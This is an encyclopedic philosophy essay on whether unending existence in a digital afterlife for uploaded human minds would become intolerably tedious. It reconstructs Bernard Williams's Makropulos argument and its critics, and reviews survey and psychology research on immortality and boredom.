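# Tedium and the badness of unending existence in a digital afterlife

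## What an unending digital afterlife would be

Mind uploading is a hypothetical procedure that would copy the contents of a person's brain, living or dead, into a computer and run them as a program. The resulting person is called an upload. A digital afterlife is a simulated world in which uploads live on after their bodies have died. Novelists have used the idea since the 1950s. Philosophers are interested in it partly because it revives the old question of whether living for ever would be good for the person who did it. The English philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that it would not, because any human life without end would sooner or later become intolerable. He was writing about people with bodies, and an upload's circumstances differ in ways that are relevant to his argument.

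### From a brain to a program

The most likely route to an upload destroys the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Technicians fix the dead brain chemically, cut it into sections some tens of nanometres thick and image each one. Software then traces the neurons and their connections through the images, and modellers use the result to build a working network, which they tune with recordings of living brains. The aim is an emulation, a model that behaves as the original did because the same internal causes produce its behaviour. A chatbot trained on someone's diary doesn't achieve this. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would either recall the memory or report that it had none.

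According to the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, scientists had basic models of nearly all the neurons in a nematode worm and in a fruit fly, which has about 140,000, by May 2026. The institute estimates that emulating a human brain, which has 86 billion neurons, is a few decades away.

Whether such a program would be the person who died is a separate question. Gäb (2023), in *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, traces the hope of survival to two assumptions. The first is that a person consists of a continuing flow of thoughts, memories and character, whatever body carries it. The second is that these mental states are computations that could run on any suitable machine. Many people reject one or both. The physician and philosopher Raymond Tallis (in *Technoimmortalization*) objects that information is general by nature, so no amount of it could make up one particular person.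 When Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience*, surveyed 2,657 neuroscientists, 34.69% agreed that a human being is a set of functions that could run in different physical substrates. In another survey, reported by Gizmodo, neuroscientists gave a median estimate of about 40% for the chance of emulating a whole brain from preserved tissue, though their answers varied widely. The discussion below assumes, for the sake of argument, that uploading works and that the upload is the same person who died.

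### How an upload differs from a person who does not age

Philosophical examples of immortality usually involve a human whose body has stopped ageing. An upload does not age either, but its speed, survival, mind and upkeep all work differently.

Take speed. An emulation advances in small steps: the computer works out the state of every simulated neuron, then works out the next state from that one. Nothing in the procedure fixes how long the hardware spends on a step. If it gets through a second of brain activity in a thousandth of a second, the upload lives a thousand seconds for each second that passes outside. Subjective time, meaning time as the upload lives through it, follows from a multiplication:

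subjective time = running speed × outside time

A digital mind running at 1,000 times normal speed would experience about two years and nine months in a day of outside time, 100,000 years in a century, and a million years in ten centuries. An extremely long life therefore does not need an extremely long-lived universe. An endless life at any fixed speed, however, would require endless outside time.

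The factor of 1,000 is an assumption about future machines. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulating a mammal's brain even in real time, with simplified neurons, still strains memory and the links between processors. High speed would also isolate an upload from living people. If an upload asked its daughter outside a question and she answered a minute later, the wait would feel to it like most of a day. An upload could also be paused, and after a ten-year pause it would notice only that the outside world had changed.

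Copying improves an upload's odds of survival. Stopping ageing, as Tallis points out, would not protect anyone from accidents or new diseases. Suppose an ageless person runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of a fatal accident every year. That person would live 1,000 years on average, have about one chance in 22,000 of reaching 10,000, and be certain to die eventually. Now suppose that each stored copy of an upload runs the same yearly risk, that the copies fail independently, and that somebody replaces the lost ones at the end of each year. The chance of losing three copies in a single year is one in a billion, but any fixed number of copies would still only postpone death. If an upload instead began with one copy and added another every year, its yearly risks would shrink so quickly that they would add up to barely more than one in a thousand over all future time, so with endless time and hardware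 it would probably never die.

This calculation assumes that copies fail independently, but a war, a design flaw or a bankruptcy could destroy them all at once. Backups also miss whatever has happened since the last save, so an upload running at 1,000 times normal speed with nightly backups could lose more than two and a half years of its life. Copies could also be run instead of kept in storage. Robert Kuhn, in Closer to Truth's *Virtual Immortality*, observes that if a self can be duplicated once, it can be duplicated any number of times, which leaves several people with an equal claim to one past.

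An upload's mind is also open to editing. People already change their moods and desires indirectly, through drugs, therapy or habit. An upload's memories and desires are stored values, so it could in principle delete a memory or revive a lost appetite directly. Such deliberate changes, called self-modification, require more knowledge than uploading does. A technician might copy a brain's wiring faithfully without understanding it, but a useful edit requires knowing which part of the wiring does what. Zanichelli and colleagues count working out function from structure among the field's unsolved problems. Uploads might therefore exist for a long time before they could alter themselves precisely, although a finite memory would force them to forget some things anyway.

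Finally, an upload depends on a host, meaning whoever owns or runs the computers. Gäb opens with a deathbed scene in which a man offers to move the patient to his firm's cloud servers for a small fee. The fee might not stay small, since the Allen Institute expects that emulating one human brain would take something like an entire data centre. An ageless human could grow their own food, but an upload needs someone else's electricity and repairs at every moment. The host can also speed the upload up, pause it, copy it, edit it, delete it or refuse to delete it. Members of the public see the danger. When Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, asked people to rank thirteen possible drawbacks of uploading, mental abuse or torture came first with 95 points. Loss of meaning had 71, hacking 66 and ownership of one's own mind 64.

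### Kinds of unending existence

People use "living for ever" for several different prospects, and an argument against one of them may leave another untouched.

If a woman buys 100,000 years of subjective time on a machine that will run for a century and then stop, her life will be very long but have a fixed end. Even if Williams was right that a life without end must at some point become intolerable, her life may end long before that point. A critic of her purchase would have to show how quickly a person's reasons for living run out, which is harder than showing that they eventually do.

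An indefinite life has no scheduled end, though accident may end it. An upload on a single machine with no backup would have such a life, because some fault will eventually destroy it, but nobody can predict when. One participant in the survey by Thornton and colleagues said that knowing they would die helped give life a purpose. Even if that is true, it is no objection to this upload's existence, because the upload also knows it will die. But the upload doesn't know even roughly when, so an argument that people need an expected span of years to tell early from late and plan accordingly would fully apply to it.

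Optional immortality is an existence with no fixed end that the person can choose to end. Give a man as many backups as he likes, together with an exit, the power to end his own existence for good. If he tires of everything after 40,000 years, he can stop. A proof that everybody tires in the end would show that he will use the exit one day. It would not show that he was wrong to begin, and in practice his immortality would turn out to be a very long life whose length he chose. (A good deal hangs on what it takes for an exit to be real.)

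Now suppose that the host restores the same man from a backup each time he deletes himself. This is compelled immortality, an endless existence that the person cannot leave, and for him the same proof implies endless misery. He is not helped by the standard reassurance that anyone who has had enough can stop, or by evidence that most people would enjoy their first few thousand years.

An upload can also be unable to leave a simulation that is not endless. If a host locks an upload into a simulation on Friday evening, runs it at 1,000 times normal speed and returns two days later, about five and a half years will have passed for the upload. This is not compelled immortality, because the confinement ended. Arguments about consent and captivity therefore apply to it, but arguments about the tedium of eternity do not.

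### What surveys have asked

Few surveys distinguish these prospects, and some that seem relevant measure something else. A YouGov poll for the Victoria and Albert Museum, reported in The Week's *Only one in six Britons want to live forever*, was about living forever in general, not uploading. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023) was about uploading, but it measured moral approval, which people can give without wanting to be uploaded themselves. Its 1,007 participants read a story in which tiny robots replace a scientist's neurons one by one, his body collapses and he wakes inside a computer. On a scale from 1 to 7, average approval of his conduct was 4.58 among people who did not believe in an afterlife, 4.21 among the uncertain and 3.91 among believers.

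Mou, Lan and Lu (2025), in *Emerging Media Use and Acceptance of Digital Immortality*, came closer to the question of endlessness. In 2023 they surveyed 462 Chinese adults aged 18 to 44, most of them with a university degree. One scenario described a person whose body dies but whose consciousness becomes digital signals, stored permanently online. Participants wrote down how they felt about it, and coders rated 27.8% of the usable answers positive, 33.7% neutral or uncertain and 38.5% negative. For permanent life in the body, 67.2% were negative. Either respondents were not reacting to permanence alone, or they did not take the word very seriously when it applied to data. The digital scenario did not mention any way for the person to end their existence. Another scenario, "digital death", concerned erasing a dead person's accounts and other traces, not an upload's decision to stop.

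The most informative answers come from a small survey by Thornton and colleagues. Its 128 participants, recruited online, spent an average of 71 minutes on a website that told the stories of two fictional uploads through clips from a television comedy and a video game. Afterwards, 38% said they would upload if their body were dying, compared with just over a quarter of the 82 people in an earlier survey in 2020. Life as an avatar in a virtual world, which is roughly what a digital afterlife offers, was the least popular form of existence, and just over half wanted a physical body. The clips may have influenced these answers, and the survey had no control group to measure by how much.

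The researchers also asked participants to choose between living for ever and an extension, defined as "a fixed term of extra life which you decide". Of the participants, 41% chose the extension, over a third chose immortality, and around a quarter wanted neither. The extension was shorter than immortality and also put the person in control, so either difference could explain why people preferred it. Several comments suggest that endlessness mattered, because people expected to be bored, lonely or exhausted. Control clearly mattered to some participants too. One rejected immortality because "you would have no choice but to live", and others compared it to a life sentence. Yet one of those who chose immortality did so on condition of being able to end it, which the researchers had neither promised nor ruled out. These participants understood immortality differently, and the researchers did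 not ask them to compare an endless life they could leave with one they could not.

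## Categorical desire and Williams's dilemma

Several of the people whom Thornton and colleagues surveyed expected an endless life to bore them, and Williams had tried to prove that it must. His essay *The Makropulos Case* (1973) takes its title and main example from a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. A court physician to a sixteenth-century emperor tests an elixir of life on his daughter, Elina Makropulos. A dose lasts 300 years. By Williams's reckoning she is 342 when the play begins, because she has been 42 for three centuries. She is now a famous singer, but she has become bored, cold and indifferent. In the end, she says, singing and silence are the same. She refuses to drink the elixir again and dies, and a young woman destroys the formula while some older men protest.

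Elina had something close to optional immortality, since she could let her life end by not drinking the elixir. Williams claims that anyone in her position would eventually have as little reason to drink it as she did.

### Lucretius and the reason to stay alive

Williams begins by defending the ordinary belief that death is bad for the person who dies. The Roman poet Lucretius, following the Greek philosopher Epicurus, had denied this. He argued that once people are dead, nobody is left to miss the pleasures of life or to mind the funeral. He also argued that dying later gains nothing, since someone who dies at ninety will be dead for ever, just like someone who dies at thirty.

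Williams answers that if a woman wants something, she has a reason to prevent whatever would stop her from getting it, and death would stop her from getting most of what she wants. She has this reason even though she won't be around afterwards to feel disappointed. A follower of Lucretius could reply that many desires depend on the assumption that one will be alive. A man who wants dinner tonight assumes he will be alive tonight, so dying at noon would not frustrate his desire. Williams calls such desires conditional and accepts that they give nobody a reason to stay alive, so Lucretius would be right if people had no other desires.

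To show that people also have desires that don't depend on assuming they will be alive, Williams imagines a man who faces something dreadful, seriously considers suicide, and decides to go on. Some desire must have settled the matter, and it can't have been one that he holds only on the assumption that he will be alive, because he was still deciding whether to stay alive. Williams calls a desire that can settle this question a categorical desire. For most people the question never comes up, because they have so many categorical desires.

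Gorman (2017), in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, suggests a rough test for whether a desire is categorical, which is to see whether it completes the sentence "I want to stay alive so that I can ...". Bringing up a child or travelling the world would fit, but wanting to dress youthfully if one reaches one's nineties would not, because it gives nobody a reason to live that long. The object of a desire does not always show which kind of desire it is. One person may want to finish a book only if she is going to be alive anyway, while another stays alive in order to finish it (Mitchell-Yellin 2021, *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*). A desire can also change from one kind to the other. Altshuler's *Immortality, Identity, and Desirability* (2015) gives the example of an eager wish for a second date, which after enough dating may turn into a way of filling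 Saturday night. Categorical desires can therefore disappear without being satisfied.

Williams doubts that the bare wish to stay alive is enough for someone who is asking whether to go on living. Such a person needs something to live for, though Williams doesn't think it has to be one great purpose. In a later paper, which Gorman quotes, he describes a nexus of projects and holds that life would lose its meaning only if a person lost all or most of them. An upload that could no longer garden, for example, could still have enough other projects to give its life meaning.

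This answer to Lucretius implies that dying is a misfortune for a person as long as she has categorical desires. Old age may give her reasons not to go on living, but Williams treats ageing as an accident of biology that technology might remove. Without ageing, she would seem to have a reason each day to put death off, and so to want to live for ever. That conclusion assumes that her categorical desires never run out, and Williams argues in the rest of the essay that they would.

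### Two conditions on a life worth wanting

Williams sets two conditions that an endless life must meet for someone to have reason to want it now. The identity condition is that "it should clearly be me who lives for ever". The desirability condition, which many commentators call the attractiveness condition, is that the future life must be adequately related to the aims for which I now want to survive. Categorical desires give a person reason to go on living, so the endless life must offer some hope of satisfying them.

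A future can meet the identity condition and still fail the desirability condition. Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, illustrate this with Jeff McMahan's case of a twenty-year-old whose disease will kill her within five years. A cure would give her about sixty more happy years but transform her personality. She would hate the music she now loves, drop her friends for people who irritate her and devote herself to plans that now strike her as bizarre. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse. They didn't run a survey, but even reasonable hesitation would show that a long and happy future can fail to appeal to the person who would have it.

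Commentators disagree about how much the identity condition requires. Tanyi and Karlander (2013) argue in *Immortal Curiosity* that Williams treats identity as physical, and Altshuler agrees that the condition matters little to the argument. Mitchell-Yellin reads it more strictly, as requiring the present and future person to share some categorical desires. On that reading, Elina's story is hard to make sense of. If she has lost all her categorical desires, the bored woman in the play is not Elina. If she still has them but they no longer move her, something other than desire must explain why they once did, and Mitchell-Yellin suggests that it is what she values. The physical reading avoids this puzzle and fits the text better, since Williams treats bodily continuity as enough to meet the condition.

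It would, however, be a problem for uploads, which have no bodily continuity with anyone. Williams had argued in the 1950s that having a dead man's memories could not make someone that man, because two people might have them at once. He would probably have said that an upload fails the identity condition. If we grant that the upload is the person who died, this objection no longer applies, but the upload must still meet the desirability condition.

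### Four models of an endless life

Elina's own life is Williams's model of a person who goes on indefinitely with one settled character. It clearly meets the identity condition. Williams thinks it fails the desirability condition in the long run, though it seems to meet it at first because she goes on living much as people already do. Eventually she had been through every kind of event that could "make sense to one particular human being of 42". If similar events kept recurring, so that each love affair ran the same course as the one before, it is strange that she put up with it, and the pattern must have come to feel inescapable. If her experiences varied without limit, it is hard to see how her character stayed the same, unless they happened to her without really affecting her. She ends up detached in either case. Williams thinks company would not help much. If everyone took the elixir,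 Elina would no longer have to hide her age, but the others would have the same problem she had.

A series of separate lives might avoid this. Suppose that every eighty years a person loses his memories and character and acquires new ones. Williams objects that most actual beliefs in reincarnation fail the identity condition, because they provide no way to tell one person's rebirth from the birth of somebody else. He then grants enough bodily continuity to fix that, and argues that the model still fails the desirability condition. A person deciding whether he wants his next life can judge it by his present desires, but those will be gone by the time it begins. If he sets them aside, he has no way to judge it as something for him. He might reasonably fear pain in the next life, since pain hurts whatever one's character is, but that could only give him a reason to avoid the life. Williams admits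 that this is the one model that would attract him if it made sense, because a person in it would always be living an actual life.

Williams's third model is named after Teiresias, the prophet of Greek myth who lived as both a man and a woman. In it, someone leads a series of very different lives, which stay fresh because they vary and are connected because the person remembers them all. Williams objects that such a being could not have a character. Having a character involves wanting some things and not others, and people's wants both shape their experiences and result from them. He thinks someone who had wholeheartedly wanted everything in turn would be a phenomenon and not a person. They would have no settled aims, so the desirability condition would have nothing to apply to. This is his briefest argument and probably his weakest. A man who has been a soldier, a monk and a father remembers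 wanting incompatible things and still has a character. Williams would have to show that a thousand such changes differ in kind from three.

The last model is a life of total absorption, for which philosophers have usually proposed intellectual inquiry. Inquiry justifies itself, seems to open up endless new questions, and allows people to lose themselves in it. Williams first sets aside everyone who has no taste for it, since eternal study would offer them nothing they now want. Even for a person who loves inquiry, he argues, its rewards depend on her as well as on the subject. She brings other concerns to her work, and there is no reason to expect it to stay fulfilling if it were all she could do or even conceive of doing. Supposing that she loses herself in it completely doesn't help, because that puts both conditions in doubt. She might not get what she wanted in wanting to survive, since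 she could hope only that the inquiry continues, and somebody else could continue it.

### Boredom as a kind of perception

It may seem that all this could be put right by removing the capacity for boredom. Williams anticipates the suggestion. If boredom were only an unpleasant side effect of endless life, like a headache, people could imagine it away. He describes it instead as something close to a perception, by which a person registers "the poverty of one's relation to the environment". Perceptions can be accurate or inaccurate. A visitor who is bored in a gallery may simply have failed to notice what is good about the pictures, but a man who is never bored may have failed to notice that nothing around him matters to him any more. Removing his boredom would be like disconnecting a fuel gauge, which does not put petrol in the tank. Williams adds that one could keep an immortal content by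 removing his awareness of other times, interests and possibilities. He regards this as a loss of consciousness and not an improvement in the man's circumstances. (Boredom comes in several kinds, and not all of them fit his description.)

Williams's account makes it harder to answer him with a list of good things to do. Beglin (2017), in *Should I Choose to Never Die?*, emphasises that the person's relation to her environment is impoverished, not the environment itself. The world may contain unlimited worthwhile activities, and she may even recognise that they are worthwhile, yet be unable to care about any of them. But Williams then has to explain why a relation that has held up for eighty years must eventually fail, and a finite supply of novelties would not explain it.

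Williams concludes that death "tends to be either too early or too late". While a person has categorical desires, dying would deprive her of something she wants, so it is too early. Once those desires are gone, she is in Elina's condition, so it is too late. Death comes just before that point only by luck. Even a person with an exit would have no reason to use it until her desires had failed, and if she waited for that, she would leave slightly late. How much this matters depends on how bad the interval before she leaves is and how long she lets it last, and Williams estimates neither.

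### The argument in steps

Pereira and Timmerman have reconstructed the argument as a list of premises, and so has Gorman. The version below draws on both reconstructions. A dagger (†) marks each premise that rests on facts about human minds that an upload might be able to change.

1. A person has reason to want a future life only if she will be the one living it and it is adequately related to the categorical desires she has now.
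2. Over an endless life, her character either stays much the same or changes until her later life is no longer adequately related to those desires.
3. † If her character stays much the same, she can come to care about only a finite number of pursuits.
4. † Each of those pursuits stops engaging her after a finite time and never engages her again.
5. So if her character stays much the same, she will one day have no categorical desires and no way to acquire any. (From 3 and 4.)
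6. † Anyone in that state is intolerably bored and has no reason to go on.
7. If her character changes so far that her later life is no longer adequately related to her present desires, she has no reason now to want that life. (From 1.)
8. So she has no reason to want a human life without end. (From 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7.)

Step 5 rests on a simple calculation. If someone could care about 10,000 pursuits and each held her interest for fifty years, she would exhaust them in 500,000 years. An upload running at 1,000 times normal speed would exhaust them in 500 years of outside time. The conclusion follows only if the number of pursuits and the time each stays interesting are both finite. An unlimited supply of fifty-year pursuits would last forever, as would a single pursuit that never became boring. John Martin Fischer, the best-known of Williams's critics, denies that every pleasure wears out.

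The claim that a settled character allows only finitely many pursuits is about human psychology, as Williams acknowledges by appealing to what a human life is. An upload could perhaps add new tastes to its mind whenever the old ones failed. But if the additions were large, its character would no longer be much the same, and step 7 would apply. The claim that interests wear out for good depends on how human attention fades and how much people remember. Self-modification could alter both, and forgetting might alter them without any deliberate change. An upload could directly falsify only one of the two claims in step 6. It could delete the feeling of boredom, but on Williams's view it would still have no reason to go on.

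Step 1 is a claim about what counts as a reason, so no edit could make it false, though an edit could change which desires it applies to. An upload might give itself a strong desire that its successors have new desires and satisfy them, whatever those turn out to be. Williams considered a natural version of this wish and replied that the person would still have to be able to understand how, given her character, those later desires could be hers.

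### How much change is too much

Step 2 leaves out the most familiar kind of life, in which a person changes greatly but gradually. A woman of seventy may share few aims with the girl she was at seventeen, and nobody concludes that the girl had no reason to grow old. David Benatar makes the same point about children, as Pereira and Timmerman report. Small children have none of the categorical desires they will have as adults, so Williams's condition seems to imply that they have no reason to grow up. Sophie-Grace Chappell compares a long life to a rope made of overlapping threads, none of which runs the whole length.

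Tanyi and Karlander defend Williams with his later theory of reasons, on which a person has a reason to do something only if it serves her present motivations or ones she could reach from them by sound deliberation. They use this to explain what makes a future life "adequately related" to a present one. A scholar who could reason her way from law to legal history, and then to medieval Latin, has reason to be interested in the Latin. Saul, who persecuted Christians until he had a vision on the road to Damascus, could not have reasoned his way to the life of St Paul, so he had no reason to look forward to it. Williams also excludes motivations produced by brain surgery or hypnosis. He would presumably exclude desires that an upload wrote into itself too, even if it had deliberated soundly about whether to do so.

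Tanyi and Karlander distinguish a single choice to live for ever from a repeated choice to live for another fixed period, which is the kind Elina faced. Someone who renewed her life every 300 years could consult the desires she had by then, so an endless life might consist of choices that were each reasonable. They think Williams could respond that a person cannot bring herself to do certain things, and that these limits would keep her character from changing indefinitely. But they concede it is unclear how rigid such limits are, and an upload could presumably edit some of them away.

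Altshuler traces the dispute to two ways of thinking about survival, looking ahead and looking back. In an example from Derek Parfit, a young Russian nobleman wants to give his land to the peasants but fears that he will become a conservative who keeps it. He sees this change as the death of everything he cares about, and it does not console him that it will be slow. In old age, he will probably think that he merely grew up. Altshuler argues that anyone deciding whether to want immortality has to look ahead, because one can never look back on the whole of an endless life and judge it. That seems right if the choice is made once and for all. But if the nobleman can reconsider every few decades, he never has to judge the whole, and the objection from gradual change still largely holds.

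### What Williams was claiming

Philosophers also disagree about how strong a conclusion Williams was defending. He is usually taken to hold the boredom thesis, that any endless human life would necessarily become intolerably boring. Aaron Smuts takes Williams to mean that an immortal must keep exactly the same categorical desires forever or become someone else, and objects that people acquire new ones all the time. Gorman considers this too uncharitable. On her reading, the two conditions describe a limit on everyone, not just immortals, because people can acquire new desires only if they are able to identify with them.

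Suppose a bored immortal takes up the oboe because she has concluded that she needs an interest. Gorman compares this to a traveller's interest in finding her seat on an aeroplane. The traveller wants to find it only because she wants to get to London, and nobody would stay alive for the seat. A pursuit that someone adopts purely to keep herself going will be alien to her in a similar way. There may therefore be infinitely many worthwhile pursuits but only finitely many that a particular person could take to heart. Gorman notes that Williams cannot establish this limit just by ruling out desires that conflict with a person's character, because removing a finite number of items from an infinite collection leaves an infinite one. Williams needs a fact about human psychology that makes the remainder finite, and he asserts it without establishing it. Narrowing an interest need not make its objects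 finite either, since an interest in whole numbers might shrink to an interest in primes, of which there are infinitely many.

Gorman concludes that whether an immortal runs out of categorical desires depends on her particular psychology, and adds that nobody is well placed to predict her own case. Williams wanted a stronger conclusion. He writes of Elina's boredom that "it is enough, almost, that she has a human character at all". He concedes a little with "almost", but he also denies outright that her fate depended on contingent circumstances.

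Others think the essay is really about meaning. Mitchell-Yellin notes that Williams says he will argue that immortality would be meaningless, but then talks mostly about desire. If meaning depends on what people value, Mitchell-Yellin argues, an immortal has less to fear from satisfying her desires than from outliving the things she values. A life may also be boring without being meaningless. Thaddeus Metz, whom Pereira and Timmerman discuss, says that Mother Teresa's life would have had meaning even if every moment of her work with the poor had bored her, because she helped so many people. This is a good reason to distinguish boredom from meaninglessness, although Williams could answer that Elina's boredom, unlike Mother Teresa's, leaves her with nothing she wants to achieve.

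Beglin explains the loss of meaning differently. People who devote themselves to a marriage or a cause give it a central place in a limited life, partly by passing over the alternatives. If someone had several hundred sincere marriages, it is unclear how central any one of them could be. In a shorter essay, *Immortality, Boredom, and Standing for Something*, he says that an immortal risks losing the possibility of her life standing for something. This fits Williams's remark that memories of other times and interests would bring discontent, and it suggests that forgetting might protect an immortal. But Beglin doesn't think the loss is inevitable. Someone might commit herself for ever to a single cause, such as justice, or might care about each marriage as important now without needing it to be important to her life as a whole.

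Hauskeller, in *When Death Comes Too Late* (2021), interprets Williams more modestly. He accepts that critics may be right to doubt that everyone runs out of things to live for, but argues that Williams needs only the claim that running out is not unthinkable and that, if it happens, the person will have died too late. This is much easier to defend, but it gives up the proof that Williams thought he had. A danger that is merely thinkable has to be weighed against what the extra years would bring. Behrendt, in *The Future Is Not What It Used to Be* (2022), finds a neglected danger in Williams's essay, that a long-lived person may become alienated by changes in the world that she does not want. Burley, in *Immortality and Meaning* (2009), is more sceptical than any of these. He argues that neither Williams nor his critics have firm grounds for their claims, and suspects that the debate is not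 yet conceptually coherent.

Beglin thinks that philosophers have paid too much attention to whether the boredom thesis is true, and asks instead whether a person should choose never to die. She should not if the thesis is true, but very little follows if it is false, because a single contented immortal would refute it and she may not resemble that person. She would want some assurance about her own case. Beglin uses this to explain Williams's remark that "nothing less will do for eternity than something that makes boredom unthinkable". Fischer had found this demand puzzling, since mortal lives are worth living despite a fair amount of boredom. Beglin takes the demand to be that a person cannot seriously imagine herself ending up like Elina, and argues that it is stricter than anything we ask of a mortal life because a mistake would last for ever.

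Beglin has in mind a permanent decision to become incapable of dying, which for an upload would mean compelled immortality. Elina never faced that choice, since she could always refuse the next dose. Beglin considers whether an immortal might escape into a permanent coma if things went badly. He replies that anyone who wants that reassurance has already conceded that giving up death is risky, and that permanent unconsciousness is very much like death.

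## Boredom, alienation and suffering

Beglin's prospective immortal wants to be sure she will not end up like Elina Makropulos. Elina is bored, cold, indifferent and joyless all at once, and Williams calls the whole condition boredom, so it is not obvious what the prospective immortal should fear. People can have one of these troubles without the others, and what relieves one may make another worse.

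### Four complaints with one name

An uploaded concert pianist who still plays in a digital afterlife might be bored by an hour of scales until she stops. This is passing boredom with a situation. If scales, concerts, friends and everything else have bored her for thirty years, her boredom is lasting and general. She might instead play with full concentration and enjoy it, but think that it no longer matters whether she plays. She would then have lost meaning without being bored. Or she might love the music as much as ever, but be alienated from a world that has changed around her, where nobody else listens to it or remembers why anyone did.

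A new piece would cure a musician's boredom with scales. It would help little if nothing interested her. If she felt that the world had left her music behind, a new piece in the current style might make things worse.

Loss of meaning is the hardest of these to separate from the rest. Mitchell-Yellin describes valuing something as a cluster of dispositions to think it good, respond to it emotionally, see oneself as having reasons to respond, and feel moved to protect or promote it. A person can have some of these dispositions without the others. A bored pianist may still think music is good long after it has stopped moving her, and a game can hold someone's attention for years although he thinks it worthless. A digital afterlife could supply such games without limit, so a host might end its residents' boredom and still leave them with nothing they value.

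Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin classify boredom by what the bored person lacks. Someone with content-boredom has no categorical desires left, while someone with motivation-boredom still has them but cannot find the energy to act on them. On Williams's account, a person with content-boredom loses nothing she wants by dying, but a person with motivation-boredom loses the chance to do everything she has been putting off.

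Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin deny that content-boredom is inevitable, a claim they attribute to Williams. They suspect that people who find the claim plausible are picturing life's pursuits as the books in a large but finite library, which an immortal would eventually finish. But new diseases to cure, novels to read and people to befriend keep appearing. This is a good answer to the fear that the world will run out of things to do, but not to Beglin's version of the worry, in which the person can no longer care about them.

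### Whether repetition is enough

Williams blames Elina's state on repetition. Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009), in *Immortality without boredom*, reply that he has confused two kinds of boredom. Situational boredom is a response to particular experiences, and repeating an experience can produce it. Habitual boredom is chronic and general. As Behrendt summarises their argument, research associates habitual boredom with people who have abandoned their goals in life or never had any. Repetition would therefore explain situational boredom, but Elina's boredom is habitual, and she doesn't fit the usual background for it because she had pursued goals for centuries.

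Behrendt is not persuaded. She argues that categorical desires include everyday concerns as well as great ambitions, so no sharp line separates losing interest in particular experiences from losing one's goals. Over a long enough life, many small losses of interest could add up to a general and chronic one. Elina might have tired of singing, then of travel, then of lovers, until she had no goals left.

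That sequence is possible, but it requires old interests to fade faster than new ones form, and repetition alone does not guarantee this. Someone who tires of one pursuit every decade and takes up another every nine years never runs out. Bortolotti and Nagasawa have therefore found a gap in Williams's explanation, but they have not shown that lasting boredom is unlikely. An association between boredom and having no goals also does not establish which comes first, since people may abandon their goals because they are bored.

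### Having all the time in the world

Motivation-boredom would have a different cause. The philosophers Todd May and Martha Nussbaum both connect the seriousness of human pursuits with the knowledge that time is short. May wanted to be a novelist but became a philosopher because he could not be both. An immortal could be both, and would always have time to start the novel later. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin warn that an immortal could put off a project forever if she reasoned every day that she could do another one first and start this one later.

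They answer that most immortals could not rely on having more time. They distinguish medical immortality, which is immunity to ageing and disease, from true immortality, which is invulnerability to death from any cause. A medical immortal could still die in an accident, such as a fall from a cliff. They quote Stephen Cave, who reports a calculation by the longevity researcher Steven Austad that such a person would live 5,775 years on average. Her life would still be finite and unpredictable in length, so she would have some reason not to put things off. They conclude that, since true immortality is impossible outside religion, people need not worry about motivation-boredom.

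This reply is weaker for uploads. An upload whose host keeps adding independent backups might never die, and it could know that its chance of dying was tiny. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin discuss a similar case, which they call robust immortality, in which a person could die but never will, and knows this. They suggest that she might feel lucky and resolve to make the most of her life. That may be true of her, but an upload has less reason to feel lucky if its host will not let it die.

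The better reply to the argument that immortals could delay everything endlessly is that some opportunities expire even if the person does not. The pyramids are crumbling, a child takes its first steps only once, and someone in agony wants relief now. A simulated world would have fewer of these deadlines, because a host could keep its pyramids intact for ever and replay any scene on request, but relationships between residents would still create some. The argument is also weaker than it seems. If an immortal loses nothing by postponing her novel, she gains nothing either, so she has no reason to wait if writing is what she most wants to do. She lacks only the pressure of a deadline, and people differ a good deal in how much they need one.

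### What psychologists have found

Psychologists usually define boredom as an unpleasant state in which a person wants to do something engaging but can't. *Boredom in Psychiatric Disorders* (Gurrieri, Gambini and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on its causes. People become bored when an activity seems pointless, or when it is too easy or too hard to hold their attention. An upload that could not follow what was going on around it might therefore be as bored as one that found everything familiar. Boredom can be sluggish or restless. The review describes it as a signal that pushes people to look for something more rewarding, and distinguishes it from apathy, in which motivation itself has diminished, and from anhedonia, a reduced capacity for pleasure.

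By this definition Elina may not be bored, because a bored person wants to be engaged and she seems to have stopped wanting anything. That sounds more like apathy. Williams's view of boredom as a kind of perception doesn't depend on the ordinary meaning of the word, so evidence about ordinary boredom applies only indirectly to her. Gurrieri and colleagues warn that boredom overlaps heavily with apathy and depression, and that the evidence for separating them comes mostly from questionnaires that people filled in once.

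Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues (2014) ran the best-known experiments on how unpleasant boredom gets, reported in *Just think*. They asked students to sit in a bare room for 6 to 15 minutes without phones or pens and entertain themselves with their thoughts. In the first six studies, with 146 participants, average enjoyment was 5.12 on a nine-point scale. In another study, enjoyment averaged 3.20 among 15 students who just thought and 6.87 among 15 who could read, listen to music or browse the web. The researchers then added a button that delivered an electric shock. Among participants who had already felt the shock and said they would pay to avoid another, 12 of 18 men and 6 of 24 women pressed the button at least once in 15 minutes, and one man pressed it 190 times.

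Wilson and colleagues concluded that many people would sooner hurt themselves than be alone with their thoughts. Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, re-examined the data and disagreed. The average enjoyment rating was slightly above the midpoint of the scale, which was labelled "somewhat enjoyable". Most participants never pressed the shock button, and only 17% pressed it more than twice. Of the 18 who pressed it, 14 gave curiosity as a reason and four mentioned boredom. Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) replied in *Would you fund this movie?* that they had initially expected people to enjoy thinking and were surprised by the results. Average enjoyment was 4.97 when participants had time to choose a pleasant topic beforehand and 4.94 when they did not.

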